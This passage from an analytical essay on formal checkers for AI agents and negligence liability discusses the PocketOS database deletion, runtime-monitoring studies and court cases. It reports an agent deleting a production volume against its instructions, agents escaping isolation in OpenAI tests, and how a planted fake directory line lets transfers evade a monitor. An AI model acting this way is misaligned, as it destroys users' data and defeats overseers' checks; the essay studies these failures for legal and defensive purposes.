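Railway already had a protection against this kind of mistake. A customer who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its request to an older API, which deleted the volume at once. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that API. In the meantime, PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

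PocketOS had no formal checker. Its rules against destructive actions were in the agent's instructions, so no proved guarantee failed. But the incident shows how an agent can break complete mediation without anyone attacking it. A checker attached to Railway's website would have had nothing to check. A checker on the commands the agent ran could have blocked the web request only if a rule recognised the deletion inside it. If Railway's own interface had enforced the rule, the rule would have applied to every request, whoever or whatever sent it. Crane similarly argues that enforcement belongs in the services an agent calls.

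The two companies disagree about who left the route open. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. A court dividing responsibility would have to resolve this disagreement, and a proof about a checker's rules would not help it do so.

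Larger companies have had similar failures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### When the monitor lacks the facts

A rule about earlier events depends on a record of those events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an established program for checking sequences of events against formal rules. They wrote five general rules, each forbidding one type of risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money, unless an approval came first. The recordings came from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from steps that look harmless individually.

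The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also flagged 29.3% of ordinary runs (36 of 123), too many for a company to block flagged runs automatically. The main cause was missing data, since none of the 6,899 AgentDojo recordings and only six of the STAC recordings contained an approval. Without approvals, a rule against unapproved transfers flags every transfer, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

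Kekatos and colleagues repeated the STAC test with VeriMon, a monitor whose code has a formal proof of correctness, and it flagged the same 347 attacks, so a better monitor would not have helped.

These gaps are partly due to how the benchmarks were designed. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and can't approve anything afterward. In 52.5% of the 1,980 recordings the researchers examined from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark used in several studies above, the customer gave explicit permission before a change. An airline's conversations may therefore contain the facts needed to apply its rules, provided the airline records them in a form the monitor can use.

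False facts are a worse problem than missing ones. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the researchers wrote a more precise rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. They then planted a one-line fake directory entry for the attacker in the material the agent read. The table compares three versions of the rule.

| Transfers the rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged | Flags removed by the planted line |
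|---|---|---|---|
| Any without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Any to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| The same, but trusting only answers to the agent's own lookups | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

With the second version, one planted line hid most of the transfers that the monitor would otherwise have caught. The monitor applied its rule correctly, but the attacker had just made the payee "known". The third version stopped this attack, though an attacker who controls the system the agent consults could still get through. Without the planted line, the second and third versions gave identical results, so a company that tested only ordinary cases could not have told the weak rule from the strong one.

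All of these figures measure what a monitor would have flagged in replays, not what the agents would have done after a block.

Most monitors also have little to check when the harm lies in what the agent tells someone, as when Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger a wrong answer. Kekatos and colleagues ran their rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that includes privacy leaks, misinformation and unsafe advice. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. The researchers conclude that someone or something must also judge the content.

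### What happened with earlier verified software

Engineers who prove software correct met these problems before AI agents. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that had computer-checked proofs and were designed to keep data consistent across several computers. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and disks, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. One server, for example, crashed when a client's request arrived in more than one piece. Two of the tool bugs could have let an incorrect program pass verification.

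The study is good evidence that verification helps but is not enough on its own. Many of the known bugs in comparable unverified systems were in the protocols, where the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the verified systems. But the study covered only three systems, all prototypes. For an AI agent, the equivalents of the faulty connecting code are the link between the checker and the booking system, and the software that turns booking records into facts.

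A careful developer can say in advance where such faults might remain. seL4 is a formally verified kernel, the core part of an operating system. Its *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted, including about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as specified. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing leaks, in which an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes.

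A recent dispute over verified cryptography concerns how a company described its proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant in a formula, were in the specifications and proofs themselves. In a post titled *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, objects that the maker marketed libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance".

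*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), the maker's reply, says that the code repository documents which parts have proofs and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. The reply is from February, while the latest version of Kobeissi's paper, which reports four errors in specifications and proofs, is from June. But the two sides agree on a good deal. Bhargavan acknowledges that developers had twice found errors in the specifications of an older verified library, describes testing as equally essential for verified and unverified libraries, and says the company has begun rewriting its documentation to be more precise.

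### How people respond to a proof

Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP*, a paper on what proofs about software are worth, that experts and everyone else understand "proved secure" differently. An expert takes it to mean secure against the attacks the proof covers, while other people may think it means secure against any attack. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though one of the top results for seL4's proofs explained why they don't guarantee this. This count is a crude measure of belief, since some of the pages may have been rejecting the claim. But experts can find these proofs hard to understand too. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

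Psychologists have studied a related tendency called automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, these participants were more likely to miss it than participants without an aid. Some also followed the aid's advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

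The experiment makes false assurance plausible but cannot show how common it is among companies that use formal checkers. The participants reacted to a machine's alerts minute by minute and had no proof or certificate to consider, whereas an airline decides over months how many reviewers to employ. A more direct test would give reviewers the same records of an agent's work, tell only some of them that the agent has a verified checker, and compare how many errors each group finds.

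A company could also cut human review for reasons that seem sensible. Suppose an airline's agent makes ten errors a month, of which four are forbidden refunds and six are wrong answers about fares. A human reviewer catches 80% of both kinds, so two errors get through. The airline then installs a checker that stops all the forbidden refunds, and dismisses the reviewer to pay for it. All six wrong answers now reach passengers, so harmful errors have tripled even though the guarantee holds and the refund figures are perfect. If the airline had kept the reviewer, only about one error a month would have got through. These numbers are invented, but harmful errors can increase in this way whenever a checker replaces a broader precaution.

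Proofs can still justify moving effort from one kind of testing to another. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools that ignored the verified code and tested its connections to everything else, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. An airline could likewise spend less time testing its checker and more on the booking data and the other routes to a payment.

It would have to keep doing this as the system changed. Bhargavan notes that verified code may lose its guarantees when somebody modifies it, so the company reruns its proofs after every change. If the airline gives its agent a new tool for issuing vouchers, the old proof about refunds will remain valid but won't cover vouchers. Staff may also switch off a checker that interferes with their work. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules can lead developers to disable protections entirely.

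### When "provably safe" is a deceptive claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make deceptive claims. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the company meant to deceive. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

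On that test, a supplier that calls its checker "provably safe" takes a considerable risk. Suppose it has proved only that the checker blocks refunds the rules forbid. An airline could reasonably take "safe" to cover the accuracy of the rules, the reliability of the data and perhaps the agent's answers to passengers as well. A list of conditions in a technical appendix might not correct that impression, because the FTC considers the overall impression a claim gives. The supplier could more safely say that the checker blocks every refund the airline's rules forbid, as long as all refunds pass through it and the booking data are correct.

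In 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million to settle FTC allegations that it had misrepresented its AI tool as able to make any website comply with accessibility guidelines. A claim that a checker makes any agent comply with its rules would be much the same. However, no court ruled on the allegations, and the case did not involve a mathematical proof. A supplier with such a proof would have a better basis for its claim, as long as it claimed no more than it had proved.

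Companies make absolute claims about agents without mentioning proofs. In the post about the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab recommends a newer way of connecting agents to Railway and says its fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". A fixed set limits what an agent can ask for, but the agent may still use a permitted tool at the wrong time or on the wrong data.

The UK Ministry of Defence developed a computer chip called Viper for uses where a failure could kill people, and promoted it as formally verified, although its developers never completed the proof. *User Threatens Court Action over MoD Chip* (1990) reports that Teknis, an Australian company building railway-crossing controls around the chip, threatened legal action for alleged misrepresentation. The ministry replied that criticism from Cambridge University concerned the rigour of the proof, and that nobody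 had found an error in the chip's design, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of the UK Parliament. That may have been true, but a customer who pays extra for a proof has a grievance if the proof is incomplete, even if the chip works.

A passenger harmed by an airline's AI agent cannot sue under the federal act, which leaves enforcement to the FTC, but many state consumer laws let customers sue. She might struggle to show that the supplier's marketing affected her, since she probably never saw it. The airline did see it, and is the more likely claimant. The airline also has to be careful about repeating the supplier's words, for instance to its insurer.

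### A list of assumptions as evidence

An honest supplier will list the conditions under which its guarantee holds. In a negligence case, that list can become evidence that the company that received it could have foreseen the harm. Suppose the supplier's documents warn that the checker does not cover refunds that the accounts department pays on request. If the airline still lets its agent email that department, and the agent has a passenger's refund paid to a fraudster, the passenger's lawyer can cite the warning to argue that the airline knew about the gap.

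Not writing such conditions down would be a poor defence, though some companies may think it safer. A court can ask what a sensible company would have foreseen as well as what this one recorded, and accidents like the PocketOS deletion have made some of the risks public knowledge. The list can also help the airline if it tested each condition and fixed the problems it found, because the list is then a record of careful work.

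Defenders of formal methods argue that explicit assumptions make a guarantee easier to question than an ordinary safety claim. According to seL4, a complete list of assumptions lets people decide whether to trust a system by examining a few small pieces instead of reading many thousands of lines of code. By contrast, a line Crane quotes from Cursor's documentation says its guardrails "can stop" actions that might destroy live systems. The line does not specify which actions or under what conditions, so it is hard to say whether the PocketOS deletion contradicts it. With FORGE's guarantee, a lawyer would know to ask whether every refund went through the monitor and whether the facts the monitor received were true.

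This is a good argument for preferring a stated guarantee to a vague one, but it assumes that the list of assumptions is complete and that someone can check it. Murray and van Oorschot compare such lists to the fine print in an insurance contract and point out that non-experts cannot verify them. Some assumptions are left off the list. In one proof about a processor, they found questionable assumptions by studying a formal model of about 7,000 lines, although they thought these were unlikely to matter. An airline's rules would usually be much shorter, but a passenger would still need an expert to read them, and the airline's own logs to find out whether the conditions held on the day she lost her money.

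## How would a court weigh formal enforcement in a negligence claim?

Once a passenger's lawyer has the airline's rules and logs, the next question is whether the airline took reasonable care. In the United States a jury usually decides that question, and in England a judge does. Either will want to know how likely and how serious the harm was, and what the airline could have done to prevent it.

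### Burden, probability and loss

The best-known version of this comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. A deckhand and a harbourmaster carelessly rearranged the barge's mooring lines, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. The barge sank because its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody else was aboard to notice the leak.

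Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He said the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. He thought it fair to expect someone aboard during daylight working hours in a harbour as busy as this one.

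The division of damages is just as useful for thinking about a checker, because the court held the attendant's absence against the barge owner only for the harm an attendant would have prevented. An attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the men handling the lines would have ignored him, so the owner could recover in full for the collision damage. But an attendant could have called for help from two nearby tugs with pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

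Jurors seldom see the formula. Under the standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lawyers and appeal judges use the formula to organise arguments about that question, and it is most persuasive when someone can put rough figures on B, P and L.

With AI, the cost of an adequate precaution is often difficult to estimate. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a hospital that uses a model because it detects patterns doctors cannot see. Doctors could not verify the model's answer however hard they tried, so nobody can say what an adequate check would cost. Htin warns that courts may then infer from the accident itself that a precaution was missing.

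The burden of a formal checker is much easier to estimate. The airline can measure the hours its staff spent writing rules, the delay the checker adds, and the number of legitimate requests it blocked. It can also roughly estimate P from the log of blocked actions, if someone separates the correct blocks from the mistaken ones.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the airline's agent handles one million conversations a year and sometimes sends a refund to the wrong person. Each time, the passenger who was owed the money loses $300. All the figures in this example are invented.

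| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds without the checker (0.4% of conversations) | 4,000 |
| Wrongful refunds with the checker (0.05%) | 500 |
| Loss avoided (3,500 × $300) | $1,050,000 |
| Running the checker and maintaining its rules | $250,000 |
| Wrongly blocked requests (5,000 × $40 in staff time and delay) | $200,000 |
| Total burden | $450,000 |

An airline that went without the checker would avoid a burden of $450,000 and expose its passengers to $1.05 million in losses. Based on these numbers, a passenger could fairly call the airline careless. She could not count refunds the airline gave to passengers who were not entitled to them as part of the losses, because those refunds cost only the airline.

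The result also depends heavily on the number of wrongly blocked requests. At 20,000 a year, or 2% of conversations, the burden reaches $1.05 million and the formula no longer supports using the checker. That rate is quite possible, since Tether wrongly stopped 4.7% of harmless runs in its tests. However, those were coding tasks, and most people who write to an airline are not asking for a refund.

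The airline may also have cheaper protection already. Suppose its booking system refuses most payments to strangers' accounts, so that only 0.1% of conversations end in a wrongful refund without the checker. Adding the checker would then prevent 500 wrongful refunds, worth $150,000 in total, but would cost $450,000. Existing protection is also why gates added nothing in Reddy and colleagues' retail tests.

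Now suppose the airline has installed the checker, and the passenger who sues is one of the remaining 500. Her lawyer will look for a precaution that the airline did not take. A daily comparison of refunds paid with the names on the bookings might cost $50,000 and recover the money in 400 of the 500 cases, saving $120,000. The airline would be careless for not making that comparison, even though it already spends $450,000 on the checker. The checker can be evidence that the airline took one worthwhile precaution, but the airline can still be liable for omitting another.

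### The same checker when the harm is a false statement

Suppose instead that the agent gives wrong answers about fares in 0.3% of conversations, and that each wrong answer costs a passenger $300. The checker would prevent none of the 3,000 wrong answers or the $900,000 in losses they cause, so its benefit in the formula is zero for this harm.

A passenger who relied on a wrong answer will usually sue for negligent misrepresentation, the branch of negligence that deals with careless statements. Her lawyer might argue that the airline should have made the agent quote the published fare rules. If doing so costs $200,000 a year and avoids $450,000 in losses by halving the errors, the airline was careless not to do it, and its use of the checker is not evidence otherwise.

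A company that pays for mathematical proofs might still impress a jury, so the passenger's lawyer would ask the judge to exclude the proof as irrelevant. That request should succeed unless the airline could connect the proof to what the agent told the passenger.

### What other companies do

Most companies that deploy agents probably have no formal checker, and an airline without one will point this out. The leading US authority on that defence is an earlier opinion by the same judge, *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the New Jersey coast when a gale came, and each lost a barge. With working radios, the crews would have heard the weather warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater.

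In *T.J. Hooper*, the Second Circuit held the tugs' owner responsible even though shipping companies did not generally supply radios. In the extract on Whitney's economics course page, Hand observes that only one line did so, while the others relied on sets their crews owned. But an adequate set cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. Judges still quote the opinion for the principle that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. The claim arose under a towing contract and concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy, but lawyers treat the opinion as the standard authority on custom in negligence.

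A passenger could compare checkers to those radios. The comparison works well for a simple check on a single dangerous action, such as a refund to an account that does not belong to the passenger. It is weaker for a full set of formal rules, which may take months to write and may block many legitimate requests. Radios also gave much the same benefit on every tug, while a checker's benefit varies with the model and the tools it already uses.

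An essay in Noema takes a narrower view of negligence, arguing that AI developers are liable only for omitting well-established precautions that a claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. *The T.J. Hooper* is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a precaution be well established, because only one shipping line supplied the precaution in that case. The essay's claim is more plausible as a prediction of how cases will go, because a claimant who cannot point to common practice needs an expert to persuade the jury that the whole industry is wrong, which is expensive.

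Courts do give weight to custom. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether the barge needed an attendant at night, and said that custom should perhaps control if the harbour's custom was not to have one. An airline that does what careful airlines do will therefore often succeed in defending a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make custom matter less after a catastrophe. A developer whose carelessness caused the catastrophe could face penalties or extra damages if it had not used a precaution that at least one comparable developer used.

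### What statutes require

A company that breaks a safety statute is in a much worse position than one that departs from custom. If the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm she suffered, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. Compliance helps a defendant much less. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US tort law, compliance is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the defendant should have taken further precautions. The usual reason is that legislators set minimum requirements for a whole industry and cannot foresee every situation.

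Some legislatures have given compliance more weight. Without such a law, an airline whose checker enforces a statutory rule has good evidence that it complied with that rule, but a jury could still decide that the airline needed to do more.

A company's own rules can count against it. Suppose the airline forbids changing a booking without the passenger's confirmation, and its agent changes one anyway through a tool the checker does not cover. The passenger can offer the rule as evidence of what the airline considered careful. US courts generally let juries consider such rules without treating them as the legal standard, partly because companies might otherwise stop writing strict ones.

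### English and Canadian courts

English judges weigh similar considerations. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent in accepting so small a risk. Lord Reid added, in a passage Ramakrishnan cites, that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. A passenger could similarly argue that if the airline could not make its agent safe enough even with a checker, it should have left refunds to its staff.

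In *Ryan v. Victoria (City)* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada listed the likelihood of harm, its gravity and the burden of preventing it as factors in judging reasonable care, along with custom and regulatory standards. A motorcyclist had fallen when his front tyre caught in the gap beside a railway track on a city street. The gap complied with the regulations, but the court still found the railway negligent.

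For AI in particular, English courts can consult the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted with other experts. The taskforce issued the final version on 7 July 2026. A senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce, as Pinsent Masons notes, and courts have often cited its earlier statements on other technologies.

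According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects courts to judge care by looking at industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested its model. It also considers professionals likely to be in breach of duty if they do not properly investigate an AI system, particularly a new one or one from an untested provider, or if they exercise no oversight over its outputs. If a court applied the same reasoning to an airline, the airline would still have to investigate any checker it bought and keep some human review.

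According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce also thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A checker's rules could therefore be used as evidence against its owner. An airline that wrote a rule against refunds to strangers' accounts plainly foresaw such refunds, so if the agent makes one by a route the checker does not cover, the airline will find it very hard to call it unforeseeable.

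The supplier of the checker may also be liable. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that an application developer is more likely to owe a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to address risks of harm. A supplier that regularly maintains the airline's rules fits that description better than one that sells a program and does not maintain it.

### How coding standards reached a jury in *Bookout v. Toyota*

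Few juries have had to judge a company's care by the quality of its software, but an Oklahoma jury did something close to this in *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013). In 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry when the car sped up and crashed. The crash badly injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

Her lawyers called Michael Barr, an expert on software that runs inside machines, who had studied the source code for the car's electronic throttle. Barr testified that the code departed in many thousands of places from MISRA C, a set of guidelines for writing car software in the programming language C. No law required Toyota to follow those guidelines, but Barr cited the departures as evidence that the code was likely to contain serious errors. He also testified that a fault could stop the software task that controlled the throttle, and that some of the fail-safes meant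 to catch such a fault ran inside the same task.

Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash. NASA engineers had earlier examined the throttle system for US regulators and found no electronic cause of dangerous acceleration. Nobody could show that the fault Barr described had occurred in this car on that day. The jury still awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

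The case offers only limited guidance for an airline, because it was a product liability trial and a verdict binds no other court. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the coding guidelines mattered compared with the fail-safes or the skid marks on the road. But the case shows that a judge may let a jury hear about departures from a voluntary technical standard, and that a jury may infer a fault from poor engineering without direct proof.

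Barr's point about the fail-safes also applies to AI agents. A reference monitor outside the model avoids that weakness, because a malfunctioning model cannot switch it off. But if the airline runs the monitor inside the same program as the agent, and the agent can edit that program, an expert will say that the two can fail together.

### What the airline would put in evidence

AI companies already defend themselves by describing their safeguards. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had taken reasonable steps, including building guardrails into its models and testing them before and after release. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; the developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. The Raine complaint alleges that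 OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week when preparing the model for release.

An airline with a formal checker can offer more precise evidence than this, and the passenger's expert can attack it more precisely.

| Evidence from the airline | What it supports | How the passenger's expert might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal rules in force that day, and the written agent policy | The checker covered this kind of action | The formal rule omits a case that the written one includes |
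| The proof, with its conditions | A forbidden action could not pass through the monitor | The agent had a route around the monitor, or the proof concerns an older version |
| The log of the incident | Which facts the checker had and what it decided | The facts were false, or the log leaves out other tools |
| Test results, including wrongly blocked requests | The checker worked in practice | The supplier chose easy cases or tested a different model |
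| Records of how staff reviewed the logs | The airline corrected problems it found | Staff saw a pattern of errors and did nothing |

The proof is probably the hardest piece of evidence to refute, but its relevance is the easiest to challenge. An expert has little chance of finding a mistake in a computer-checked proof, and a jury would struggle to follow the argument. Opposing counsel could far more easily ask the airline's witness whether the agent could send email, which a proof about refund rules would not cover. Under the US federal rules of evidence, expert testimony must help the jury decide a fact in dispute. An airline's expert who has verified the refund rules may say so, but a judge could stop the expert from calling the agent safe.

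Records of ordinary maintenance may matter more than the proof. A jury can understand that the airline added a voucher tool in March and did not extend its rules to cover it until June. It can also understand a test of the checker on 2,000 old requests that staff had already decided, with a list of the checker's errors and the changes the airline made in response.

Missing records could weaken the airline's defence. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks an English court may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep information contributed to the uncertainty, or may treat the claimant's evidence more generously. This could happen to an airline that keeps only the checker's verdicts, without the facts behind them.

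The taskforce also expects simulations with different guardrails to help prove causation. A formal checker suits this well because an expert can feed the logged facts into an amended rule and show whether it would have blocked the refund, and anyone who repeats the test will get the same result. But replaying the log cannot show what the agent would have done after the block. If agents in similar tests often find another way to make the payment, the airline can argue that a better rule would have made no difference.

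US federal courts do not allow a claimant to prove negligence by showing that the defendant took a precaution after the accident, because allowing this might discourage companies from making improvements. If an airline installs a checker the week after a harmful refund, the claimant cannot use the checker as evidence that the airline was careless before. The claimant can still use it to show that a checker was feasible, if the airline disputes this.

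Ramakrishnan identifies a related problem that no rule of evidence fully solves. A company that tests its product creates a record of the risks it knew about, which a claimant can use to seek punitive damages, so some companies may prefer not to test. A court would make this worse if it gave credit for a checker but ignored how the airline had tested it, because the airline could earn the credit without looking for gaps.

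### When the only loss is money

The passenger's claim may fail before a court considers any of this evidence, because US negligence law generally imposes no duty to avoid causing pure economic loss unless a contract, invited reliance or some other special relationship connects the parties. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money after relying on accountants' careless report on a client's finances. The lender could not recover the loss in negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants.

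The rule protects some of the companies behind an agent more than others. The passenger bought a ticket from the airline and used its website to ask for help, so she may have a claim in contract or be able to show a special relationship. She has no dealings with the developer of the model or the supplier of the checker. If the supplier writes one of the checker's rules badly and she loses $300 as a result, she will usually have no negligence claim against the supplier, however careless it was. Credit for formal enforcement would then be of little use to the supplier, because it already owes her no duty.

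The result is different if the agent causes physical harm or damages property. An agent that changes a patient's medication record can injure the patient, and the hospital owes her a duty of care. Formal enforcement is therefore more likely to matter in a negligence claim against a hospital than in one about a refund.

Ramakrishnan thinks the economic-loss rule produces unacceptable results for AI. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's business profitable. Under the present rule the developer, like the accountants, does not have to compensate the victim. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". Because a general duty to avoid causing economic loss would reach much too far, Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty for developers to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did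 it.

*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) is the best legal support for this. New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded a third party, because the bank knew or should have known that he was likely to commit fraud. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was ordinary pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even more closely connected to an agent's fraud than the bank was to its employee's, since the developer made the agent. Another argument is that leading developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour and should not be able to deny responsibility for it later.

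That second argument is weak for an individual victim, who probably never heard of the promise and did not rely on it. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this and suggests that governments relied on the promise on the public's behalf, which would extend the usual doctrine. Courts have also long worried about exposing defendants to claims of unlimited number and size. A popular model talks to hundreds of millions of people, so a small error in defining the new duty could be very expensive.

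Ramakrishnan also considers a case closer to the airline passenger's, in which a customer accepts and relies on an offer made by a malfunctioning customer-service agent. Ramakrishnan sees a plausible argument for letting the customer sue the developer, partly because neither contract nor agency law seems to make the business liable. But the UK taskforce thinks courts in England are likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The business may therefore be liable there, at least for false statements. If the passenger can recover from the airline, she has less need for a new claim against the developer.

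### Tracing a failure to a careless act

A passenger who is owed a duty still has to identify what the airline or developer did wrong. With an ordinary AI model this may be very hard, because even the developer may not be able to explain why the model sent a refund to a stranger. Expert help is also scarce, and Ramakrishnan points out that many specialists outside the leading AI companies used to work for them, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

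Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine. If the claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, she would have enough evidence of breach to reach the jury, and the jury could find breach without expert evidence or further evidence about the developer's conduct. The flaw might be conduct that would be a serious legal wrong if a person did it, or conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety. A stronger version of the doctrine would require the developer to prove that it had taken care. Under either version, the claimant would still have to prove that the malfunction caused her injury.

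The idea extends *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was careless. Many US states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

AI models sometimes fail even when everyone has been careful, so a failure is not always good evidence of carelessness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful airline makes 500 wrongful refunds a year and a careless one of the same size makes 4,000. If half the airlines are careless, 89% of wrongful refunds come from careless airlines, and a jury could reasonably infer carelessness from the refund alone. If there are twenty careful airlines for each careless one, the figure falls to 29%, and the inference would usually be wrong. A single failure therefore becomes weaker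 evidence of carelessness as more companies adopt good precautions.

Ramakrishnan avoids much of this difficulty by limiting the doctrine to egregious behaviour, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. A careful developer should make such failures very rare, so one of them is stronger evidence of negligence than a misdirected refund is. But the limit excludes many ordinary errors by customer-service agents, and these are the cases in which a claimant, such as a passenger who lost $300, is least able to afford an expert.

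Ramakrishnan also considers the objection that claimants who need not prove fault have less reason to investigate it. Lawsuits sometimes expose dangerous practices and lead regulators to act, and the public would lose some of that information. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation mainly for the public's benefit, and that claimants will investigate anyway because evidence of bad conduct can increase damages. The complaints against OpenAI over suicides support the second point, since they contain detailed allegations about its internal decisions. Those complaints concern deaths, however, and a person claiming the price of one fare will not investigate an airline so thoroughly.

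Htin proposes a broader rule that would apply even when the failure was not egregious. Unexplained harm from an AI system would create a presumption of negligence, which the developer could rebut by showing that it had followed a recognised process for managing risk. This would help claimants who cannot explain a model's behaviour, but it could also let a developer escape liability by producing complete paperwork for a process that had missed an obvious danger.

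A formal checker often makes it easier for the passenger to trace what went wrong. Suppose the airline's rules forbid refunds to strangers' accounts, its checker has FORGE's guarantee, and the agent makes such a refund anyway. The passenger does not need to know why the model requested the payment. Either the request bypassed the checker, the checker used incorrect facts, the formal rule misstated the written one, or the checker itself was defective. The airline or its supplier was responsible for each of these, and the logs should show which failure occurred.

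The airline may still have an innocent explanation. A fraudster could have altered the booking records in a way no reasonable airline would have detected, or a reputable supplier could have sold it a faulty monitor. But the airline would have to explain a specific failure in a system it had chosen and connected. It could no longer answer that nobody knows why AI models do what they do.

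## What does the Air Canada chatbot case show?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger because its chatbot had given a wrong answer about a refund. The case is good evidence that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but it gives almost no guidance on which precautions would have been enough.

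### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the reduced fare for bereaved relatives. According to a chatbot on the site, passengers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out requests made after travel.

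Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for it on 17 November, and the two sides were still exchanging emails in February, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The airline did not pay.

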